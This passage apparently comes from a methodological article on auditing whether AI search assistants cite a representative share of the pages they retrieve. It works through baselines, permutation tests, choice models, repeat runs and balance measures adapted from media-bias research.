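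Some link between retrieval and citation is inevitable, since the model cannot cite a search result it never received. The gap between 32% and 2.8% is still large, and the 32% may be an underestimate because search results change over time and the replay took place mostly after the original collection. The replayed searches explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days of the collection but only 14% for the first two weeks. The gap was smaller in a smaller dataset about business software, where retrieval explained 30% and page features 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

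The model's own queries can cause part of the skew. In the replay, 28% of ChatGPT's queries named a brand that the user had not mentioned. When the model had recommended a brand for the same question without searching, it included that brand in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. A model already inclined to say that the policy reduced employment might search for "job losses" and then cite the resulting pages fairly.

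Searching in several rounds gives a model more opportunity to do this. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 in Thinking mode ran about 12 queries per answer over three rounds. The share of queries restricted to a named website rose from 25% in the first round to 55% in later rounds. This may be good research practice, since the first round's results help show where to look next. But if the later rounds mostly look for support for one side, the final pool will contain more evidence for that side, and the citations will appear more representative. An auditor can check for this by recording the pool after each round.

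The pool also changes when someone asks the same question again. Over 20 runs, GPT-5.3 retrieved an average of 96 distinct pages per question and GPT-5.5 retrieved 132, and more than 40% of these pages appeared in only one run. An auditor should therefore compare each answer with the pool from its own run. Combining the pools from many runs shows more of what the search could have returned, but every page still comes from the same search system. To judge whether that system is skewed, the auditor needs an independent reference, such as a systematic review of the research.

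Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded the searches, the pages found and the citations together. On each of the 18 days before the US midterm elections, they asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races and collected more than 15,750 answers. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. More than half of its citations were to news, and it almost never cited government or campaign websites. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' sites.

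These comparisons are between models, so they do not show whether Claude found government websites but did not cite them, or rarely found them. An auditor could use the records to find out by comparing the share of government pages among each answer's search results with their share among its citations. The auditor would also have to account for republished stories. Among news outlets, Claude relied most on Yahoo, which republishes other outlets' stories, while GPT relied most on the news agency AP. The two models' news sources may therefore differ less than the website names suggest.

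### What developers, API users and outsiders can establish

| Auditor | What the auditor can see | Claims the auditor can support |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the assistant | Queries, ranked results, discarded pages, the text given to the model, and citations | How much the search and the selection step each contributed to the citations |
| API user | The queries, results and opened pages that the provider discloses, and citations | The selection shift relative to the disclosed pool, for that model and interface |
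| Outsider | Finished answers and their links | What the assistant cites, and whether the links support the text |

A developer can log every step and rerun the selection on a saved pool of retrieved pages. But the company is then checking its own product, and outsiders can't verify the result without the records. Strauss and colleagues propose that providers attach two standard fields to each retrieved page: a fixed identifier, such as a code computed from its address, and the relevance score the search gave it. Outsiders could then count the pages the model left out and check whether any ranked highly. This would still depend on providers logging every page.

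What API users can see depends on the interface as well as the provider. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, the record of a search usually includes the queries, and only reasoning models can open pages or search within them. OpenAI's *Input Items* lists the search results and the consulted sources as optional fields, so an auditor has to request them in advance. OpenAI describes Chat Completions, another of its interfaces, as returning only the answer and its cited URLs, which isn't enough to measure selection. Google's API gave Chen and Koudas the queries and the sources that Gemini used, but no ranked list of results, so they could study the effect of rank only for ChatGPT.

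Results from an API may not apply to the consumer product. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 80 questions 20 times through OpenAI's API and also collected up to five pages of Google results. Together, the API and Google results contained only 28% of the pages that GPT-5.3 cited on ChatGPT's website and 26% of those that GPT-5.5 cited. Some of this mismatch is ordinary variation, because the pages ChatGPT retrieves also differ from run to run. The figures rose to about half when the researchers compared websites instead of pages, so an API audit is a better guide to which websites the consumer product cites than to which pages.

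Researchers can study the consumer product more directly by recording what it sends to the browser, as Jiang and colleagues did, or by asking users to donate their logs, as Amani and colleagues did. These records support claims about the product people use, but they can be incomplete. For example, the queries were missing from 261 of the 1,600 GPT-5.3 runs.

Outsiders who have only the finished answers may struggle to read even the cited pages. Seo and colleagues could download 58.3% of the unique pages that their ten models cited. The uncited pages are a bigger problem, because outsiders don't know which ones the model received. Ordinary search results are an unreliable substitute. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above them. Of all the pages that appeared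 in either list for a query, only 18% on average appeared in both. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for the model's own queries.

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, a study of AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank. But the difference came mainly from cited pages that were absent from the search results the researchers observed. Google may have found those pages through additional queries. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, has suggested that such queries now have more influence on which pages AI Overviews cite, though Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not confirmed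 this.

The study therefore supports the claim that AI Overviews cite AI-generated pages disproportionately often. It cannot establish that the model tends to select them over other retrieved pages, because the hidden searches may have returned more of them. The same limit applies to audits that use only the citations in the final answer, including many that borrow balance measures from media research.

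## Comparing the model's choices with random and rule-based selection

An auditor who has the retrieved pages can calculate the selection shift, but can't tell from the shift alone whether the model favoured one side or the result was luck. If an assistant picked five of the 20 employment pages at random, ignoring what they conclude, only 40% of its answers would match the pool's 60:40 split exactly, and the rest would show some shift. The auditor therefore needs to compare the model's choices with a baseline, which is another rule for choosing citations.

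### How the baseline changes the verdict

The simplest baseline is a uniform draw, in which every set of five pages is equally likely. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five from the 20 pages, 792 contain only yes pages, so a uniform draw would select only yes pages, as the assistant did, about 5% of the time. Two other baselines draw from only part of the pool.

| Baseline | Possible sets of five | Sets with five yes pages | Chance of five yes pages |
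|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from all 20 pages | 15,504 | 792 | 5.1% |
| Uniform draw from the top ten results | 252 | 126 | 50% |
| Uniform draw from the six well-designed studies | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The top ten results include only one no page, and half of the possible draws of five miss it. The six well-designed studies include only three yes pages, so any five of them include at least two no pages. The same five links can therefore look ordinary, borderline or impossible, depending on the baseline.

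The zero proves only that the assistant didn't restrict itself to well-designed studies, since at least two of its five links must go to weaker pages. A less strict quality baseline draws from all 20 pages but gives each well-designed study three times the weight of any other page. If the chance of drawing each set of five is proportional to the product of its pages' weights, all five are yes pages in 3.3% of draws.

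A baseline can also be a fixed rule, such as citing the first five search results. In the employment example, this rule selects five yes pages if the only no page in the top ten ranks sixth or lower, and four if it ranks higher. If a model's citations matched the rule closely over many questions, the search ranking would be enough to explain them.

The fair baseline depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The auditor can use a uniform draw from the whole pool to test whether the assistant's links differ from what it retrieved, or a draw from the top ten to test the narrower claim that the model added one-sidedness beyond what the ranking already contained. The main baseline should be a draw from the whole pool with the declared weights, because that fits the definition of "representative". The other baselines can then help explain any shift from that baseline.

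As with the weights, the auditor has to choose the main baseline before seeing the citations, because the three baselines in the table lead to such different conclusions. The auditor also has to decide beforehand whether to test for skew in one direction or both. If five "no" pages would have been equally concerning, the auditor should add the probability of that result, which raises the uniform figure from 5.1% to 5.5%.

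A plan registered in advance can still be flawed. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) describe a failed study of their own in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. They work for a company that sells measurements of how often AI assistants cite a website, and they had preregistered a plan to measure how quickly the cited pages change. They had only one pair of collection days for each of the two longest gaps, and both pairs included the first day, which turned out to be unusual. Accounting for that day removed 66% of the apparent decline over time for individual pages and 97% for websites.

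### What fifty answers can show

One answer with five yes links is weak evidence of bias, even when compared with a uniform draw. An assistant that gives each yes page twice the weight of a no page would cite five yes pages in about 16% of its answers, compared with 5% for an unbiased assistant. Seeing one such answer therefore roughly triples the auditor's odds that the assistant is biased in this way. An auditor who checks 100 answers from an unbiased assistant should expect about five to cite only yes pages.

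Pooling many answers gives a much clearer result. Suppose an auditor asks 50 questions, each of which returns 12 yes pages and 8 no pages, and the assistant cites five pages each time. Under the uniform draw, 150 of the 250 citations should go to yes pages. The variance for one answer is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 15/19, or 0.947. The last factor is there because the assistant can't cite the same page twice. Over 50 answers the variance is 47.4, so the standard deviation is about 6.9 citations.

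If the assistant cites 175 yes pages, the total is 25 above the expected number, or about 3.6 standard deviations. An unbiased draw would produce a total that high less than once in 5,000 audits. Yet the assistant would average only 3.5 yes links per answer instead of 3, a difference nobody could detect by reading one answer.

If yes is the majority view in all 50 pools, the auditor can't tell from this result whether the assistant favours yes or favours whichever side has more pages. Including questions where the majority view is no would help distinguish these explanations.

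A pooled total can also hide errors that cancel out. An assistant that cites five yes pages in half of its answers and one in the other half would reach exactly 150, although every answer is two pages away from the expected three. The auditor can detect this by averaging the squared differences from three, which would give 4 for this assistant, compared with 0.947 for the uniform draw.

### When the answers are not independent

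The standard deviation of 6.9 is correct only if selections in different answers are independent. This is doubtful if several questions concern the same subject, because the same pages or kinds of argument may recur. Suppose the 50 questions cover ten subjects with five questions each, and the numbers of yes citations in any two answers on the same subject have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The standard deviation rises to 10.2, so 175 yes citations are only about 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number.

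Testing more models on the same questions doesn't fully solve this either. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), a study that predicts which sources AI search engines cite, notes that different engines' choices on the same question are correlated. Its 819 sets of results came from only 229 questions, and the study kept all the results for each question together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise a prediction model could have memorised which sources were cited for a question and appeared to have learned something general.

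Links within one answer can also depend on each other. A model may write a sentence and then cite three pages that support it, which groups yes pages together. In an extreme case, an assistant cites five yes pages in a random 60% of its answers and five no pages in the rest. It averages three yes links per answer and has no overall preference, but its total number of yes links over 50 answers has a standard deviation of 17.3, so a total of 175 would be unremarkable. Its individual answers would still be very one-sided, so the auditor should report the typical size of the shift as well as its average direction.

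A safer method is to calculate one shift per question and estimate the uncertainty from how much those shifts vary. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of how shortening retrieved text affects citations, likewise gives every question equal weight instead of pooling the citations.

Answers collected on the same day can also share a disturbance, such as an update to the search engine, and adding questions won't reveal it. Mehri and colleagues simulated studies of how citations change between days, giving each day its own random effect. They calculated 95% confidence intervals that allowed only for variation between questions. Such intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but for a one-day gap they did so in 76% of simulated studies with 25 questions and in 16% of those with 1,600. Adding questions narrowed the intervals without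 making them more accurate, so an audit should collect answers on several days.

### Shuffling the citations within each question

Real pools differ in size and composition, and answers differ in how many pages they cite. A permutation test handles these differences without a separate formula for each case. The auditor keeps each question's pool and number of citations, randomly reassigns the citations among that question's pages, and recalculates the total shift. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large the shift tends to be when citations are unrelated to the attribute. If 20 of the 10,000 shuffles produce a shift at least as large as the model's, the probability of getting such a shift by chance is about 0.2%.

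The shuffling has to stay within each question. Suppose one pool has 18 yes pages and 2 no pages, and the assistant cites 9 and 1. Another has 10 of each, and the assistant cites 1 of each. Both selections match the proportions in their pools. But across both questions, yes pages make up 70% of the pools and 83% of the citations, because the assistant cited more pages on the question with the higher share of yes pages.

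Auditors can also account for search rank by shuffling within bands of similarly ranked pages. In the employment example, the top ten results have nine yes pages and the bottom ten have three. If all five cited pages came from the top ten, shuffling within the bands gives five yes pages half the time. If three came from the top ten and two from the bottom ten, the chance falls to about 5%, because two pages picked at random from the bottom ten are rarely both yes pages.

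The test needs retrieved pages that the model didn't cite. In Mehri and colleagues' data from July 2026, all 1,150 pages that Perplexity's developer interface returned as search results also appeared in its citations. In their records of ChatGPT's consumer interface, only 5 of the 604 cited URLs appeared among the 1,481 search results. Neither set of search results can serve as the pool of candidates, but the lists that Chen and Koudas obtained from OpenAI's developer interface can. An auditor should check how much the retrieved and cited pages overlap before calculating any probabilities.

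### Modelling each page's chance of a citation

A permutation test shows whether a preference exists, while a choice model estimates how strong it is after accounting for other differences between the pages. The usual version, a conditional logit, gives each page a weight and sets its chance of receiving a citation equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the pages on offer:

weight = exp(a × rank + b × relevance + c × quality + d × yes)

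The variable "yes" is 1 for a yes page and 0 for a no page. The software finds the values of a, b, c and d that best predict the citations. If d is zero, a yes page and a no page with the same rank, relevance and quality have the same chance of being cited. If exp(d) is 2, the yes page has twice the odds of being cited. The 175 yes citations in the 50-question example correspond to an exp(d) of about 1.7, if the yes and no pages are otherwise alike.

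Chen and Koudas fitted this kind of model to ChatGPT's choices within each list of search results. With rank alone, the model scored 26.8% on McFadden's R², which measures how much a model's factors improve its fit over a baseline without them. Adding page features and measures of how well each page matched the question and the queries raised the score to 32.5%. A stance audit would also need to label each page's conclusion, which Chen and Koudas didn't need to do for their commercial questions.

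Adding more factors to a choice model can hide the bias that the auditor is looking for. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate this with a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees and had little to do with job performance. Comparing black and white employees with the same education would have shown a smaller racial gap in promotions, because the diploma requirement had produced the gap.

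The same problem appeared in their data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. They first estimated each person's risk of carrying a weapon from all available information, then compared how often police searched people with similar risk. Officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people with similar estimated risk, and the gap was much larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded factor separately.

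Controlling for search rank in a citation audit could hide some of the model's bias. Chen and Koudas found that websites ChatGPT's model would recommend without searching ranked 1.38 times higher in its search results. At equal rank, they also had 1.60 times the odds of being cited. An auditor who controls for rank measures only the second advantage. The model's own queries may have contributed to the first, even though it may look like the search engine's doing. The top-ten baseline has the same weakness, because its 50% figure already includes any slant that came from those queries.

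Leaving rank out has a drawback too, since a search engine may rank pages highly because they answer the question well. The auditor should estimate the preference both with and without rank. If the estimate shrinks sharply when rank is included, much of the preference probably comes through the ranking, and examining the queries will help explain why.

Similarly, an auditor studying whether a model favours famous publishers shouldn't score a page's quality by its publisher's reputation. Raters could judge how useful each page is for the question without seeing its publisher or findings, following the logic of the police study. They would still miss some relevant differences, such as how clearly a page states its result, so a model that prefers clear pages could look biased. Experiments that change only a document's apparent publisher avoid much of this problem.

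### Passages that medical experts judged relevant

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually detailed data on what models select from a known pool of passages. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, two models from 2024, 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams. Each question came with the top 16 passages from a medical search system. The researchers used expert-written answers to list the facts that an adequate answer to each question must contain. Medical students then checked every passage against the list, and a passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the facts.

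Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 per question, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Compared with chance, the shares of relevant passages that the models cited are better than they first appear. The expected values below follow from the published percentages.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
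| Expected from a uniform draw | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Share of relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Expected from a uniform draw of the same size | about 26% | about 14% |

Both models picked relevant passages nearly twice as often as a uniform draw would, although more than half of the passages they cited were irrelevant. GPT-4o found more of the relevant passages than Llama mainly because it cited about 820 of the 3,200 passages, while Llama cited about 445. A perfect selector limited to Llama's number of citations could have cited only 64% of the relevant passages.

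Comparing the models with the 21.8% figure may overstate how well they chose, because Kim and colleagues pooled the passages across all questions. A model that cites less when it receives nothing useful will beat the pooled figure even if it doesn't choose well within any question. If a model had cited nothing on the 62 questions with no relevant passages and equally often on the rest, the expected share would be about 32%, and the advantage over chance would be roughly 10 points rather than 20. Shuffling citations within each question would settle this, and the researchers have released their annotations.

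A model can also leave out half of the relevant passages and lose less than half of the information. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the necessary facts, compared with 40.7% for all the retrieved passages, so it kept about three quarters of the available facts. Some of the passages it left out presumably repeated ones it cited. Llama kept just over half of the available facts.

The models were more likely to leave a fact out of their answers when they didn't cite a passage supporting it. When GPT-4o cited a passage supporting a necessary fact, coverage of those facts was 66.8%, up from 63.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. When a supporting passage was in the pool but GPT-4o didn't cite it, coverage fell from 63.2% without retrieval to 58.8% with it. This association may not be causal, because facts that are harder to explain may also be harder to cite.

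A smaller follow-up shows why a model's citations must be compared with the pool of retrieved passages. The researchers rewrote the search queries, filtered out passages that seemed irrelevant, and tested Llama on 27 published clinical cases. The share of cited passages that were relevant rose from 49.0% to 63.7%, but the share of relevant passages in the top eight retrieved also rose, from 41.7% to 53.7%. With and without the changes, the relevant share was about 1.2 times as high among the citations as in the pool, so most of the improvement seems to have come from giving Llama better passages. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and the researchers averaged the two shares differently.

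The researchers also tested the newer GPT-5.4, but only for accuracy. Ordinary retrieval lowered its score by 2.6 points on medical question sets and 5.0 points on the clinical cases, but these drops don't show how well the model chose its evidence.

### Newer models choosing among research papers

Relevance is useful for testing whether a model selects well, but a departure from chance is harder to interpret when there is no agreed right answer. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces on knowledge distillation, a technique for training one model on another's outputs. For each piece, the model received a random 30 of 120 real papers and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the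 authors, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

For each prompt, the baseline was a uniform random selection of as many papers as the model cited, from the same 30 papers. The twelve most-cited papers would receive 15.6% of all citations under this baseline, but they received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. None of 4,000 simulations of the baseline left more than one paper uncited.

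The models consistently preferred some papers, which could simply mean that those papers were better. To check, the researchers gave 53 of the same tasks to eight experts. The experts' twelve most-cited papers received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected by chance on those tasks. The models therefore weren't just finding papers that any specialist would choose. One expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison reflects few people's judgement, but the result held when that person was excluded.

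In pilot runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their choices from a uniform draw. A selection audit will likewise find little when an assistant cites nearly everything it retrieves, because there is hardly any selection to measure.

### How many times to repeat each question

The same question can produce different citations each time. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT once a day for nine days. For each pair of answers to the same question, he divided the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in either. The median overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. The text of most cited pages hadn't changed between days, so edits to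 the pages can't explain most of the variation.

This variation makes comparisons from a single batch unreliable. In one batch of running-gear questions on SearchGPT, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World 6.0%. Sielinski estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the answers. The 95% intervals were 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4.0% to 8.0% for Runner's World. He treats overlapping intervals as a sign that the difference could be noise, which is probably right here. That rule is too strict in general, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

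Sielinski needed about 40 to 50 different questions for Gemini, about 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for SearchGPT to estimate a website's share of citations with an interval five percentage points wide.

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) sent 32 consumer questions in German to four AI search engines up to ten times each. The standard error (the typical error of an estimate) for how often a source appeared fell below 10 percentage points after eight runs. That is probably too optimistic for the pages an auditor most needs to know about. If a page has an even chance of being cited, eight independent runs give a standard error of about 18 points, and it takes 25 runs to reach 10. The study's figure is presumably lower because many sources appear almost always or almost never.

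*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, warns against treating seven or eight runs as a universal standard and recommends repeating runs until the interval is narrow enough. Sielinski advises against this stopping rule because SearchGPT's intervals sometimes narrowed and then widened again as he added questions. An auditor who stopped at the first narrow interval would overstate the precision. Auditors can resolve the disagreement by running a small pilot to see how much the answers vary, then fixing the number of runs for the main study.

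At least two runs should take place on the same occasion. With one run a day, an auditor can't tell whether a page disappeared because the system changed or because of random variation. Schulte and colleagues found that answers from the same day differed about as much as answers from consecutive days, which suggests that most of the variation was random. Mehri and colleagues found the same for ChatGPT, with an average overlap of 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between runs on different days. Such runs repeat both the search and the selection, so an auditor must regenerate answers from a saved pool to isolate the selection step.

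Auditors should also calculate the shift for each run before averaging. If they merge the runs and count every page cited at least once, almost any assistant will look balanced. When an assistant picks five of 20 pages uniformly at random, each page has a one-in-four chance of being cited in a given run. After 12 runs, about 97% of the pages will have been cited at least once, although each user will have seen only five.

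For a fixed number of answers, adding new questions usually improves the overall estimate more than repeating the same ones. Under the uniform draw, the yes share in a single five-link answer has a standard deviation of about 19 points. Suppose the assistant's true shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the auditor can collect 400 answers. Asking 50 questions eight times each gives the average shift a standard error of 3.0 points, while asking 400 questions once each gives 1.4. Asking 200 questions twice each gives 1.7 and lets the auditor measure how much of the variation is random.

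## Balance measures borrowed from media-bias research

After choosing a baseline, an auditor still needs a number for how the citations divide. Counting yes links is enough for the employment example, but real pools also contain pages that take no side, more than two positions, and outlets of very different sizes. Media-bias researchers have dealt with these problems for decades, and many audits of AI citations borrow their measures.

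### Which kind of bias a citation audit measures

*Media bias in presidential elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 59 quantitative studies of how the media had covered presidential campaigns since 1948. It covered three kinds of bias. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for stories from one party, coverage bias is a difference in how much attention each party gets, and statement bias is a difference in how favourable that attention is. The meta-analysis found no significant bias in newspapers, almost none in newsmagazines, and small coverage and statement biases in television news.

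The selection shift measures gatekeeping bias because it compares the pages an assistant cites with those it could have cited. An answer can pass that test and still give one side more attention. Suppose an assistant cites three yes pages and two no pages, which matches the pool, but links to the yes pages ten times and to the no pages twice. The yes side then receives 83% of the links, an imbalance that counting documents would miss. Counting links would not detect statement bias, which appears in the wording, for instance if the answer called the yes studies "rigorous" and the no studies "disputed".

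Gatekeeping bias is hard to measure in traditional media because researchers rarely see the stories that editors reject. Human Kinetics' *Gatekeeping information in sports media* describes an early exception, a study White published in 1950. For a week, a newspaper editor noted why he turned down each story from the news agencies. He rejected 90% of them, some because he thought they were propaganda and others because he had already chosen a similar story. Auditors of AI assistants should likewise expect some omissions to be harmless, since a model has little reason to cite two pages that report the same thing.

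Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes another way to observe rejected stories, which the political scientist Tim Groeling called the "unobserved population." Four US television networks ran their own polls on the president's approval rating, so Groeling could compare the polls each network had with those it reported on its evening news. CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop for Bill Clinton than a similar rise, and 33% more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox News showed the opposite pattern. With a complete search log, an auditor can similarly compare what an AI assistant retrieved for each question with what it used.

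### Scoring newspapers by the think tanks they cite

*A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005), the best-known attempt to measure media bias from citations, had no such record. It counted how often 20 US news outlets cited think tanks and advocacy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member already had a score based on their votes, on a scale where about 50 is the political centre and higher numbers are more liberal.

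An invented example with two think tanks, A and B, shows how the method works. If members with a score of 30 cite A half as often as B, and members with a score of 70 cite A twice as often as B, then a newspaper that cites A twice as often as B also gets a score of 70. The full model works like the choice model in the previous section, with think tanks in place of pages:

weight = exp(appeal + ideology × outlet's score)

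The "appeal" term accounts for think tanks that everyone cites often, perhaps because their research is good. The same formula applies to members of Congress, whose scores are known, so the software can estimate the outlets' scores without the researchers having to judge any think tank's politics.

Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored left of centre. The New York Times scored 73.7 and Fox News's *Special Report* scored 39.7. The Wall Street Journal's news pages scored 85.1, slightly more liberal than the average Democrat in Congress.

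These scores are only meaningful if journalists and politicians choose whom to cite in the same way, apart from ideology. *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* (Nyhan, 2012) gives three reasons to doubt this. Reporters may look for technical experts more than politicians do, and liberal groups may employ more of them. Conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation may put more effort into persuading Congress than the press. The speeches also covered ten years, while the Wall Street Journal's articles covered only four months of 2002.

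Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the point about expertise and controlled for signs of a think tank's quality, such as whether its staff had titles like "fellow" or "economist". Their results changed little. Nyhan replies that some conservative groups copied these titles without doing comparable research, so the control may not capture expertise.

Groseclose also pointed out that the scores agreed with another measure, which counts phrases typical of each party. But only six outlets had both scores, and Nyhan shows that six are too few to show much. The correlation was 0.36 for all six, 0.94 when he left out only the Wall Street Journal, and −0.90 when he left out only the Washington Times. Audits that compare a handful of AI assistants are just as sensitive to which ones they include.

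Gross, Shalizi and Gelman (2011), in *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, raise the more basic objection that the method measures how far an outlet is from its audience's opinions, not how far it distorts the news. Groseclose and Milyo had themselves said that their definition of bias has nothing to do with accuracy, and had suggested "slant" as an alternative word.

They also considered a definition much closer to the one used here, under which a journalist is unbiased if they report a representative sample of the relevant facts. They thought journalists should perhaps pursue this ideal before the paper's own, but called it "very inconvenient for empirical work, and perhaps completely infeasible", because nobody could list all the facts and experts that a journalist might have used. An AI assistant's search log doesn't list every relevant fact either, but it can list every page the model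 had to choose from, so an auditor with a complete log doesn't need Congress or any other outside group as a reference point.

Nyhan's objections about expertise and marketing still apply to AI citations. If most pages answering "no" come from universities and the model tends to cite university pages, it will favour "no" pages even if their conclusion doesn't affect its choices. An auditor who thinks this tendency is justified can account for it with quality weights. Companies also now design web pages to attract citations from AI assistants, so one side might be cited more because it does this better. Comparing each answer with its own pool of retrieved pages removes the problem of mismatched periods.

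### Separating the pool's slant from the model's

*Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2017) measures how much of the slant in search results comes from the available material and how much comes from the ranking. For political searches on Twitter, it defines input bias as the average political leaning of all posts relevant to a query, and output bias as the leaning of the ranked results, with more weight on those near the top. Ranking bias is the output bias minus the input bias. The study found that both the available posts and the ranking contributed to the slant that users saw.

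An AI assistant adds another stage, because the search engine's output is the model's input. The same subtraction works if the auditor scores the pool and the citations on one scale:

score = 100 × (yes − no) / (yes + no)

The score runs from −100 (all no pages) to +100 (all yes pages). The employment pool has 12 yes pages and 8 no pages, so it scores +20. The five cited pages score +100, so selection raised the score by 80 points. This is the same shift as the 40 percentage points calculated earlier, but the number is twice as large because replacing a no page with a yes page changes both counts.

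The auditor can divide the 80 points further. The top ten search results, with nine yes pages and one no page, score +80, so an assistant that picked at random from them would add 60 points on average. The ranking doesn't explain the other 20 points, which are weak evidence of anything, given the 50% chance calculated earlier.

The auditor can, in principle, also extend the comparison back to the evidence in the world. *The Gatekeeping Function* (2012) did this for unemployment news by comparing the distribution of information in the media with the distribution in reality. If a systematic review found that the research on the employment policy was evenly split, that research would score zero, and the search would have added 20 points and the selection 80.

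Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, use the same scale for political leaning and call it the Citation Preference Index. It is the number of citations to left-leaning articles minus the number to right-leaning ones, divided by the total of the two. They designed it for an experiment in which the model always received one article from each side, so the pool scores zero and the index equals the selection shift. With an ordinary pool, the auditor has to subtract the pool's score from the index to get the shift. An assistant that cited three yes pages and two no pages from the employment pool would have an index of +20 despite matching the pool exactly.

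The index is also easy to misread. A value of 10 means 55 citations to one side for every 45 to the other, so the favoured side receives 22% more citations, not 10% more.

Readers probably notice the first links most, so Dai and colleagues suggest a version of the index that gives earlier citations more weight. The weights could be 1 for the first citation, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. An answer with three yes links followed by two no links then scores +61, while an answer citing the same five pages with the no links first scores −31. A gentler weighting, which divides by the logarithm of the position plus one, gives +45 and −11. The choice of weights can therefore decide which side an answer appears to favour, so the auditor should declare it in advance along with the other choices. The unweighted score should remain the main result, because nobody has measured how quickly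 attention falls down the list of links in these answers.

### Measuring the distance between pool and citations

A score with two ends can't describe three or more positions. Suppose the employment pool has 12 pages finding that the policy reduces employment, 6 finding no effect and 2 finding that it raises employment. An assistant cites three pages from the first group, none from the second and two from the third. If the auditor counts the second and third groups together as "no", the citations have the same proportions as the pool, even though the assistant left out the second most common finding.

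Divergence measures solve this by comparing the whole distribution of positions. If c is a position's share of the citations and p is its share of the pool, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the sum over all positions of

c × log₂(c / p)

and its unit is the bit. It is zero when the citations match the pool and grows as they move apart. For the five yes links, c is 1 and p is 0.6, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits. The no pages add nothing to the sum because their share of the citations is zero.

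The Kullback-Leibler divergence changes if the auditor swaps c and p. In the employment example, the swapped version is infinite because the pool contains a position that the citations lack. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. To compute it, the auditor averages the two distributions, measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. For the five yes links, the average distribution is 80% yes and 20% no, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.24 bits.

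| Five links from the employment pool | Selection shift on the −100 to +100 scale | Kullback-Leibler (bits) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 0 no | +80 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 4 yes, 1 no | +40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 3 yes, 2 no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 yes, 3 no | −40 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0 yes, 5 no | −120 | 1.32 | 0.40 |

In the example with three positions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22 bits, nearly as large as for the five one-sided links. But neither divergence has a sign, so a divergence alone doesn't show which side the assistant favoured. Auditors should also report the signed score whenever the positions have a natural order.

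Both divergences reward proportional citation, so they barely penalize an assistant for leaving out a small but important minority. In the earlier pool of one strong meta-analysis and 19 weak articles that disagree with it, an assistant that cites five weak articles has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.07 bits, because the missing meta-analysis is just 5% of the pool. If the auditor gives the meta-analysis three times the weight of all the weak articles combined, the divergence of the same five links rises to 2 bits. The formula is unchanged, but p is now each position's share of the total weight.

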